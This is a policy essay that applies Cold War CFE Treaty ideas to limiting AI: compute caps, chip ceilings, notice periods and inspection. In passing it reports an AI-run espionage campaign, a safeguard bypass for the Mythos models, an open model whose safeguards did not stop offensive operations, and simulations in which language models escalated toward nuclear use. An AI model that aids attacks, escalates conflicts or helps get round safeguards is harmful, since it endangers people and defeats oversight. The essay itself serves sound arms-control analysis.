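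Moscow seems to have seen the danger to both sides. Its December 2021 drafts would have kept each side's ground-launched missiles out of range of the other's territory. Lippert calls this the first formal proposal to limit a new type of weapon since the negotiators agreed on the original five. The parties' 1996 mandate for adapting the treaty had allowed them to add categories, but they kept the same list.

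The old definitions fit some drones better than others. The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, so a large drone that fires missiles and returns to base would probably count. A drone that flies into its target is closer to a missile. A small quadcopter carrying a grenade is not a combat aircraft or an attack helicopter on any sensible reading.

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers parked at several airfields, including one in Siberia. Ukraine carried out this surprise attack without using any weapon from the five categories that the treaty limited, so inspectors counting tanks and aircraft would have found nothing unusual beforehand.

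Drones have helped the defender and made tank counts a poorer guide to who could break through. The 1980s calculations assumed that an attacker could gather hundreds of vehicles opposite one sector before the defender understood what was happening. By 2025, drones watched the front in Ukraine so closely that neither army could easily do this, and vehicles that bunched together came under attack within minutes.

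Counting the treaty's five categories of weapons still has some use. Lippert concluded in October 2025 that the war in Ukraine had largely upheld the importance of conventional forces. Russia has had to take and hold ground with infantry, armoured vehicles and artillery, as armies did before drones. The five categories therefore still cover much of what an army needs for a long campaign, though very little of what it needs for a sudden first strike.

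Responsible Statecraft (2022) argued, eight days before the invasion, that the CFE framework was flexible enough to take in new technologies. The legal machinery is, but numerical limits are harder to apply to small drones, because factories and workshops can replace them in weeks and defenders need them as much as attackers do. Writing in July 2026, Lippert suggested in the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *European Conventional Arms Control* that a future agreement might restrict where states keep drones over a certain weight. A weight threshold would give inspectors something to measure, as the 16.5-tonne rule did for tanks, but it would exclude the small drones that do so much of the damage at the front. Govan (2022), in *Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, says there are no solid precedents for controlling cyber attacks or covert operations, and few people still know how to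 run a system of conventional limits.

### Autumn 2026

Ukraine suspended the 1996 flank document by presidential decree in September 2026, according to *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments*, a report on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. The document had taken the Odesa region out of the flank zone but capped Ukrainian forces there at 400 tanks, 400 armoured combat vehicles and 350 artillery pieces. Until the suspension, Ukraine was still formally bound by these caps on a coast that Russia was attacking, under a deal the parties had made largely to accommodate Russia's war in Chechnya. The suspension probably changed little in practice, because Ukraine's army was already in its fifth year of full-scale war.

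Some Europeans were meanwhile trying to reduce the risk of a wider conflict. On 10 November the independent Russian outlet Meduza summarised a Financial Times report in *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). European diplomats said their governments were ready to talk to Moscow about limits on deploying certain missiles and about reviving the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. They doubted that the talks then under way in Abu Dhabi between Russia, Ukraine and the United States would produce a breakthrough, but they wanted to be included in negotiations. None of the measures Meduza named would set a new ceiling on tanks.

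The Arms Control Association's *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, published in March 2025, argued that the treaty was beyond repair but that its mechanisms could inspire a peace deal in Ukraine. Lippert expects any end to the war to involve arms control.

Russia's public position is that it is too early for new agreements on conventional arms. On 5 December 2026 the Russian state media outlet Sputnik published an interview with Yulia Zhdanova, who heads the Russian delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna. According to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026), she said that talks with the West on conventional arms were not feasible unless they addressed the root causes of the present security crisis, and that serious work on new agreements would first require favourable conditions.

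## 2020 to 2026: which parts of an AI programme make an attack possible?

The negotiators in Vienna had a specific attack in mind, an armoured offensive through Germany. Anyone designing a limit on AI needs to be equally specific, because a component of an AI programme can enable one kind of attack and be irrelevant to another.

Two events come closest to what the 1989 mandate aimed to prevent. One, the AI counterpart of a surprise attack, is the sudden, large-scale use of AI against another state, most likely through its computer networks. The attacker would use models it had already trained and chips it already ran, and strike before the defender could repair its software or disconnect vital systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*,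 2026).

The other is a concealed sprint to a decisive lead, in which a state secretly builds AI so much stronger than its rivals' that they cannot catch up. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between Washington and Beijing to warn each other of large training runs, so that neither faces this kind of surprise. A sprint involves no fighting, so it resembles secret mobilisation more than an offensive, but rivals might respond as if to an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance.

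Crime and espionage fall below this threshold, as a raid fell below large-scale offensive action. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, cites a spying campaign run largely by AI that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign was serious but not an attempt to disable a country.

Writers on AI arms control usually look to nuclear treaties for lessons. Fujimoto and Benz chose them because nuclear weapons pose comparable dangers and superpowers have a long record of verified agreements on them. Daley draws on the nuclear test ban. No known published proposal models AI limits on the CFE Treaty, so the comparison here is original. The CFE Treaty fits AI better than nuclear treaties do in that defenders need AI, as they needed tanks. But it is a worse guide to handling civilian use, because civilians also need AI and hardly any need a tank.

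### Civilian or military, offensive or defensive

Brundage and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, were mainly interested in how AI developers could prove claims about their own conduct, but they added an appendix on arms control. They thought it was more likely to succeed under four conditions:

- a clear line separates banned weapons from permitted ones;
- the weapon seems more horrible than useful;
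- states can check that others are complying;
- few states need to agree.

AI looked weak on the first and third. Brundage and colleagues thought that states might still ban particular military uses, and that research might make offensive and defensive uses easier to tell apart. They also singled out hardware. The maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second is known, and inspectors can count chips, while anyone can copy code or a trained model at almost no cost.

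Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They compared promising "no AI" to promising "no industrialization" in the nineteenth century. A promise of "no gas" was clear, but nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops broke a promise of "no industrialization". They also noted that if only software separates a legal system from an illegal one, its owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave, a problem that tank inspectors rarely had.

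Their answer was to limit things that are visible and slow to change. A government worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones, for example, could seek a ban on all small armed drones, however simple their software. The CFE negotiators had used the same approach when they defined a tank by its weight and the calibre of its gun, which inspectors could check.

In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth were unsure whether the largest AI models justified their cost. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they were more confident that controlling large-scale computing could keep the most advanced AI from some actors. They also noted that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 had dangerous skills built in, including some that could help with cyberattacks. This made their earlier advice to restrict specific military applications harder to follow, because the dangerous skills were now part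 of general-purpose models rather than separate products.

Fujimoto and Benz want to limit computing power only for military AI, which would spare civilian developers. They expect computing power to correlate more closely with danger in military systems than in AI generally, but they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. Their plan requires someone to decide which computers are military. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

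These writers give more attention to the line between civilian and military AI than to the line between offence and defence. The CFE negotiators mostly had to worry about the second, since few civilians own artillery. An agreement on AI has to draw both lines separately, because an army can use AI defensively to find holes in its own software, and a criminal can use a commercial model to attack a hospital.

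### Cyberspace in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, restricted them to defensive work on their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking, and that the skill emerged as the model became better at reasoning about code and working on its own.

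Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview could solve 73 percent of its expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

Mosk compared the firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. Those with access more than doubled the flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent. But the number exploited did not change, and doubling disclosures would halve the share even if attackers behaved as before. So the study is good evidence that defenders found many flaws that attackers had missed, but it does not show that attacks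 became rarer. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

The programme was defensive, but only one side had it. Anthropic's terms already excluded companies controlled from China or Russia. The Chinese government could reasonably worry that the tool a rival's companies were using to repair their own software could also find holes in China's. NATO's mobile reserves had raised a similar problem in 1990, because forces meant for counterattack could also invade.

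In June, Anthropic released the next version under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. Its November announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes the same arrangement.

Fable and Mythos would belong in the same category under the rule NATO applied to Soviet interceptors, which classified aircraft by capability rather than mission. The safeguards still matter in practice, because an ordinary customer cannot simply remove them. But they reassure a foreign government much less, because it has to consider what the model's owner could do, or what the owner's government could require it to do.

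The distinction failed in another way that month. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, recount how a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. It understood that a method for getting round the safeguards had prompted the directive. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A defender would ask for the same thing, but the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use what it finds. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards.

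In October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by most websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. An attacker with similar tools could have found the same flaws, and could also study the fixes to locate them. A few days later, SC Media UK reported that attacks had worked against a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

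British officials became more worried during the autumn. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen to match. The situation was much the same on 3 November, when Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

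Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. One statement covered the exploitation of flaws and the other covered incidents at organisations. Even so, the rise had apparently been under way for weeks before the agency announced it, which is a poor sign for early warning.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had taken over software written for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems and find the gaps. They combined it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said that the weaknesses were old and the tools gave attackers no new capability, but that the speed, scale and persistence of the attacks had changed.

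This is compatible with Project Glasswing's results. Glasswing helped large software makers find new flaws, but these attackers used old flaws that organisations had failed to fix, so restricting the best model could do little to stop them.

The 2020 hope that research might separate offensive from defensive uses therefore looks weak in cyberspace, where attackers could use a defensive tool almost unchanged. AI's offensive cyber capability was also still growing. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range, in which the testers had planted no flaws.

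### Large training clusters

The four tests behind the CFE negotiators' choices also suit AI. A limited component should be needed for attack, less needed for defence, countable and hard to replace.

A training cluster is a group of thousands of chips wired together to train a model. A sprint needs one cluster, or several working together. A sudden attack needs a cluster only beforehand, because the attacker can run the finished model elsewhere. Defenders also need the models that clusters produce, as Project Glasswing showed.

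Clusters do better on the other two tests. They are hard to hide and slow to rebuild because they use a lot of power, need cooling and fast networks, and depend on a few chip suppliers. But a limit on their size would become less effective over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a state could get the same result with a sixteenth of the computing after three years.

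Daley adds that some models gain new abilities without any new training when they use more computing to answer a question. He therefore regards training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a warning sign and not a measure of what a state can do.

### Automated AI research

AI systems can write code, run experiments and help design their successors. This automated research matters mainly because it could shorten a sprint enough to leave other governments little time to notice and respond. It fails the defence test because a state that is behind needs it just as much to catch up, and researchers can also use it to make AI safer.

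Inspectors would have great trouble counting it, because the work looks like a laboratory's ordinary business and leaves behind code and ideas, which are easy to copy. They could ask what each group of chips was doing, but Daley warns that even summary records might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A government that agreed to stop could also keep a copy of the system and restart it later.

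### Offensive cyber capability

Cyberattacks and good cyberdefence both require the ability to break into networks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that human defenders cannot match the scale of AI attackers and need their own hacking agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The capability is also hard to measure, because it depends on more than the model. Riegler and colleagues built a system for finding software flaws that combined a very small model with hand-written software to spot suspicious code and check the results. It found all nine flaws they had planted. When they removed the hand-written parts, the model could not confirm any of the nine by making the program crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

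They also cite another team's work in which the same model solved between 20 and 80 percent of a set of tasks, depending on the software around it. An inspector who tested only the model could badly underestimate what its owner could do with it.

A model is also easy to replace. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Once people have downloaded an open model, no government can recall every copy.

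### Computing power to run many agents

Thousands of hacking agents working at once might disable a country's services before anyone could respond, whereas a single agent would only be a nuisance. Suppose each agent tries one network a day and breaks into one in every hundred. A hundred agents would get into about one network on the first day, and 10,000 would get into about a hundred. The smaller group could reach the same total in a hundred days, but the first victims would have time to warn the others. Computing power limits how many agents can run at once, so it matters to a surprise attack in much the same way as the number of tanks already at the border.

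Defenders need computing power too, but they can spread some of their work, such as checking their code, over many months, whereas a surprise attacker needs all its agents at once. This difference is only partial, because detecting and stopping an attack in progress also takes a lot of computing power at short notice.

Inspectors can count chips but will have trouble checking how they are used. A data centre that serves commercial customers in the morning could be running hacking agents by the afternoon. A limit on military computing alone would therefore achieve little, since an army could use commercial chips, as the Warsaw Pact had planned to use civilian trucks.

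### Links to weapons and command systems

A state can also connect AI to its weapons and to the systems commanders use to control them. Fujimoto and Benz describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US military's plan to join its forces in one network, in which AI would help commanders interpret information and act on it faster. The plan also includes nuclear command and communications.

A cyberattack does not need such links, but a fast, coordinated attack with missiles and drones might. Defenders also want many of these links, for example to shoot down incoming missiles. They can most easily do without a link that would let software launch nuclear weapons by itself. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, and did not report it as an attack. He was right, and the delay did not weaken the Soviet Union's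 defence.

These links could also start a war that nobody had planned. Rivera and colleagues, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, ran simulations in which five language models acted as national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The simulations are weak evidence of how a government would use such a model, but they give even a state that doesn't want to attack a reason for caution.

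Verification is the main difficulty. CNAS noted that an adversary probably could not observe whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command. A state can also restore a link quickly in software, although connecting many kinds of weapon and training people to use them takes much longer.

### The results together

The table gives a judgement for each component on each test.

| Component | Needed for attack? | Less needed for defence? | Countable? | Hard to replace? |
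|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training clusters | Yes for a sprint; only beforehand for a sudden attack | No | Yes | Yes, but less so each year |
| Automated AI research | Increasingly for a sprint; no for a sudden attack | No | Barely | No |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes for a cyberattack | No | Poorly | No |
| Computing power for many agents | Yes for a large, sudden attack | Partly | Chips yes, their use no | Partly, because civilian chips can substitute |
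| Links to weapons and command | Only for an attack with physical weapons | Partly, above all for nuclear launch | Poorly | Partly |

No component passes every test. Training clusters and the computing power for agents come closest, and inspectors can count the chips in both. Their main weakness as candidates for a limit is that the defender needs them too, as was true of tanks. Offensive cyber capability is among the worst candidates, even though it sounds the most like a weapon.

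### If nothing in AI is offensive

A sceptic could conclude from the table that it is a mistake to look for the parts of an AI programme that make an attack possible. Finding a software flaw is the same task whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic produced a model skilled at hacking without trying to, by improving its general ability to reason about code, so a developer that wanted to remove the skill might have to make the model worse at programming. The chips that run hacking agents also run other AI applications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that tools for detecting flaws may help attackers, and leaves open the question of how to tilt the balance towards defence.

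*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the argument furthest. It describes civilian and military AI as the same technology in different settings, and calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict one while permitting the other. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. According to the paper, AI has no equivalent measure because software is unobservable.

This argument is convincing about what a model knows, but less so about how many copies a state can run, who can use them and what they control. The CFE limits on tanks also worked by cutting a surplus, not by singling out a purely offensive weapon.

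A limit on scale could work in the same way if defenders had substitutes for computing power, as NATO had mines and anti-tank missiles. Defenders do have some substitutes. An organisation can install security updates promptly, take equipment off the internet and keep backups, and none of this requires an advanced model or helps anyone to attack. The NCSC found that attackers were using old weaknesses, which suggests that such measures would stop many attackers.

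But defenders have to fix these weaknesses, and Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that organisations had tolerated them for far too long. As long as organisations tolerate them, a limit on scale might slow an attack without preventing it.

Limits on access have a better record so far. Project Glasswing showed that a developer can give defenders a head start, and the June suspension showed that a government can withdraw access to a model at short notice. But Glasswing left out much of the world, and the suspension cut off defenders along with everyone else.

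The head start is temporary, too. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of two leading models, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Like the CFE Treaty's 42 days' notice for taking tanks out of storage, restricting access therefore gives the other side time to prepare, but only if the other side is among those who benefit from the head start.

Limits on integration would be the hardest to verify, but they are perhaps the limits governments would most readily want. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping human control over their weapons, because it has more to fear from their software than from their officers. A government also has reason to keep its own faulty program from starting a nuclear war. That makes its promise to keep human control more believable, though other governments would still have to trust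 it.

The claim that civilian and military AI are inseparable matters less if a limit covers both. In 1991 the other CFE states made Moscow count the tanks in its coastal defence units, regardless of which headquarters commanded them. A ceiling on AI chips could likewise cover every large data centre, regardless of its owner or declared purpose. This would solve the problem of militaries borrowing civilian computing. But unlike the tanks Moscow gave up, many of the chips given up under such a ceiling would be serving hospitals, banks or factories.

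## 2023 to 2026: a CFE-style limit on AI hardware, worked through

Several people have drafted limits on the computing power used for AI. Like the negotiators in Vienna, they had to find something inspectors could count and decide how much of it to allow.

### Limits already on paper

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning any civilian or military AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. Developers of systems that take 10²¹ operations or more would have to show that they were following safety rules. Miotti expected dangerous AI to need less computing as training methods improved, so the parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds.

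The longer *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or further training an existing one with more than 10²³. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a state would have to notify a new international agency in advance, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency could pause the run if it saw worrying abilities.

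The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect large university laboratories but few individuals. If the agency couldn't verify what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a version led by the United States and China, with the same ban at 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a company could keep using a model like that but could not lawfully train another. They chose a low threshold because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous ability.

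These three drafts limit computing as a stand-in for limiting capability. They also ban superintelligence directly, but that ban would be hard to enforce. The If Anyone Builds It draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test.

Mark Daley's August 2026 proposal would require warning of large AI training runs but not limit their size. In his reference case, the United States and China must declare any run above an agreed size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Daley doesn't suggest what that size should be. He thinks this could suit both governments if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expects its lead to be decisive would have no reason to join, because early warning would help its rival catch up.

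The CFE Treaty combined the two approaches. Its ceilings limited what a state could have, and its notice rules made sudden changes suspicious.

### Replacing tanks with chips

This thought experiment applies the main CFE rules to AI chips. The totals in the table are arbitrary round numbers, not estimates of how many chips exist or how many would be safe. The unit is the H100-equivalent, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

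| CFE rule for tanks | Chip version |
|---|---|
| 20,000 for each group, 40,000 in all | 3 million for all parties together |
| No state above about a third of the total | No state above 1 million |
| Lower limits in particular zones | No more than 100,000 in use at one site or linked cluster |
| At least 3,500 of a group's 20,000 in storage | At least 175,000 of a state's 1 million in storage |
| 42 days' notice to take tanks out | 42 days' notice to take chips out |
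| No more than 550 stored tanks out at once, for up to 42 days | No more than 27,500 stored chips out at once, for up to 42 days |

The site limit serves the same purpose as the CFE zones, which kept a bloc from gathering all its tanks near one border. A large training run needs many chips working closely together, so a state would find it harder to rush one with a million chips spread over ten sites than with a million in a single cluster.

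The counting rule is better than the one in the CFE Treaty, which counted an old tank the same as a new one, but its totals depend on the number format. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while the If Anyone Builds It draft converts to 16-bit or counts every operation in the format used, whichever gives the higher total. AI developers can train faster in less precise formats, and a treaty that counted only 32-bit operations would miss most of that work.

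The share limit would probably constrain the United States most, much as the original one-third rule constrained only the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead as a drawback of their plan. In 1990 the Soviet leadership accepted a similar loss partly because it could no longer afford its army, but American AI companies don't face that kind of financial pressure.

### What 100,000 chips can do in 42 days

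The If Anyone Builds It draft rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit format. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations, about 40 percent of the maximum. There are 3,628,800 seconds in 42 days. A site at its limit would complete:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,628,800 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The next table compares this site with the 16-chip cluster that the If Anyone Builds It draft leaves unmonitored. It assumes that the chips share the work perfectly, which overstates the larger site's performance.

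| Operations | 16 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² (reporting begins in the draft) | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ (ban on further training) | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (ban on training) | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-R1) | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | about 720 years | 42 days |

The treaty draft sets its hardware limit so low because a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. A limit of 100,000 chips could not support that ban, since a site could reach the threshold within hours. Such a limit could only slow down much larger runs.

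The H100 also has a faster successor, the B200, which Nvidia rates at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit format. At the same 40 percent of the rated speed, 100,000 B200s would complete about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 42 days. A treaty that counted chips would therefore let a state more than double its computing power by replacing H100s with B200s. If the treaty counted H100-equivalents instead, the site could have only about 44,000 B200s.

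### Borrowed chips and late discovery

Advance notice would be useful against a sprint. If a government announced that it would take 27,500 chips out of storage, a rival with an idle full-size site could complete a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations before those chips came out.

The rule on returning equipment works less well for chips. In 42 days, the 27,500 chips could complete about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the total for DeepSeek-R1, and still be returned on time. Returning a tank to its depot makes the other side safer, but the chips would leave behind a trained model that their owner could copy. A CFE-style treaty would have to limit how borrowed chips were used, as well as how many were out.

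The storage would also have to be stricter than the CFE's. Chips that are switched off but still in their racks could be running again very quickly, so they would have to be kept in a warehouse with no power supply or network, far from any empty building that had both. This would be expensive because a company would be storing chips that could earn money, whereas the Soviet army could fill its depots with tanks it no longer needed. At 2025 prices, 175,000 H100s would cost about $5.5 billion, and they would lose value as faster chips came out.

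Notice periods could also be based on how long construction takes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside an agreement that gets enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice so that they can stay ahead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter account of the Scher proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives that proposal's notice period as twelve months. During that time the other members could act to ensure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The CFE Treaty required 150 days' notice and let a departing state keep its army. Twelve months would give more warning, but a state that wanted to leave might simply stop cooperating,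 as Russia did in 2007.

A state planning a secret sprint would give no notice, so much would depend on how quickly others detected it. In a week, 100,000 undeclared chips would complete about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The If Anyone Builds It draft has states update their lists of chips every 90 days, long enough for the same chips to complete about 3 × 10²⁶, which is why it also requires continuous monitoring. An inspector who found 1,000 extra tanks near a border could still demand their removal, but Daley points out that if a state has already trained and copied a model, others learn of it too late to be warned.

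### Three years of better training methods

A fixed cap on chips gets weaker as developers learn to train models with less computing power. Finke notes that even under a cap below the amount developers now use, better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI.

How fast the cap weakens depends on the rate of progress, which nobody can know in advance. The table shows the effect over three years at three rates. The first is the rate Lamberth and Scharre reported for image recognition from 2012 to 2021. It is old and may not apply to today's models, so the other two are assumptions that allow for faster progress.

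| Fall in computing needed | Total gain after three years | Operations needed to match 1.5 × 10²⁶ today | Site limit that would keep the cap as tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every nine months | 16 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 6,250 chips |
| To a third every year | 27 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 chips |
| To a tenth every year | 1,000 times | 1.5 × 10²³ | 100 chips |

Even at the slowest rate, a site at the original limit could finish in under three days the work that had taken it 42 days. At the fastest rate, it would need about an hour.

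The parties could lower the limit every year, as Miotti proposed. But each cut would force owners to unplug chips they had paid for, and under the CFE's consensus rule one state could block the cut. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the head of the agency change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which a majority of a 15-member council must approve the change. In MIRI's version the United States and China can each veto such changes, which makes it easier for them to join but harder to keep the limit up to date.

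Another answer is to stop the improvements themselves. The If Anyone Builds It draft would restrict research on better training methods and more efficient chips. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The CFE Treaty didn't try to stop engineers from designing better tanks. Restrictions on research would be far harder to verify than a ceiling on chips and would interfere much more with ordinary scientific work.

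### Linked sites

A state at its limit of one million chips would have 825,000 in use, spread over at least nine sites. If it could run them all together, it would complete 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in about five days instead of 42. Connections between distant sites are slower than those inside a building, so the real gain would be smaller, but developers are working on ways to train models across several sites.

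The limit therefore has to cover linked clusters, which requires a definition of "linked". The If Anyone Builds It draft offers three tests. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines can carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to perform work together. The second test is based on capability, and would probably cover most commercial data centres, because they need fast connections to serve customers. The third is based on what the owner is doing, which can change without any visible sign. NATO and the Soviet Union had the same disagreement over whether to classify interceptors by capability or by use.

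The draft seems to allow for this difficulty. The agency it proposes could also cap the speed of connections between chips, or between a data centre and its network. This would work somewhat like a limit on mobile bridges, since a site would keep its chips but they would be harder to combine with chips elsewhere. The cap would be most useful if answering customers' questions needed much less traffic between sites than training did. The draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

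### Chips held abroad

The CFE limits did not cover Soviet tanks beyond the Urals, but those tanks would have needed weeks to reach Germany. Chips outside a treaty's area would be as useful as chips inside it, because their owner could use them over the internet.

The United States has faced a version of this problem in its export controls. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop foreign companies from renting computing power they are not allowed to buy. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions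 for American companies.

This is a one-sided restriction rather than arms control, but it shows that a government can try to count chips by user as well as by location. The adapted CFE Treaty of 1999 similarly set both national and territorial ceilings. Under a chip treaty with both, a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would count towards China's national ceiling and Malaysia's territorial one. Chips would be harder to count this way than tanks, because a tank belongs to one army for years, while a rented chip can change users within minutes and the customer may be a front for someone else. Inspectors would need the data centre's customer records, which its owner would be reluctant to share.

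A worldwide limit would remove the boundary, but it would not bind countries that refused to sign. The If Anyone Builds It draft would normally deny them AI chips and the machines for making them. That is more realistic for chips than it was for tanks, because a few companies dominate the supply. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies TSMC's machines.

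### Civilian work and finished models

A ceiling covering all large data centres would stop a state from exempting chips by calling them civilian. But the owner could still switch a chip from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, to training a new model.

Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let them install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun samples of declared work on the agency's own machines to check whether the results match. It also allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing if two-thirds of the council agree. These uses are sensible, but each exception gives a state a reason to mislabel a training run. The CFE negotiators limited many of their exemptions by number for this reason, and a chip treaty could cap the total computing in exempt runs.

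Gains made after training are harder to control because more computing time or better software can improve a finished model's results without another training run. The If Anyone Builds It draft limits further training of existing models, but its training rules don't cover methods such as prompting, which leave the model unchanged.

A ceiling on chips works better here than a threshold for training runs because it limits how many copies of a model, including hacking agents, a state can run at once, no matter when or how the state trained the model. Better software would still let each chip do more, so the ceiling would slow a large attack without setting a fixed limit on it.

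### What inspectors might learn

These checks would all require access to places that hold valuable secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley describes, think this is a main reason arms control is rare. A state must be open enough for its rival to see that it is complying, but the same openness can expose weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

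Inspections of AI hardware could expose more sensitive information than CFE inspections usually did. CFE inspectors could count tanks in a shed without learning the army's war plan. A monitor at a data centre might ask how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are being used to train. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work.

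Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make agreement harder. If a state fears that its rival will learn too much, it restricts access. The rival then has more doubts and asks for more access, which increases the original fear. AI makes this worse because it can extract more from the same records, including those a rival has stored for years. Daley wants a system in which the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected and kept, although he admits that nobody has shown such a system would work against a hostile government.

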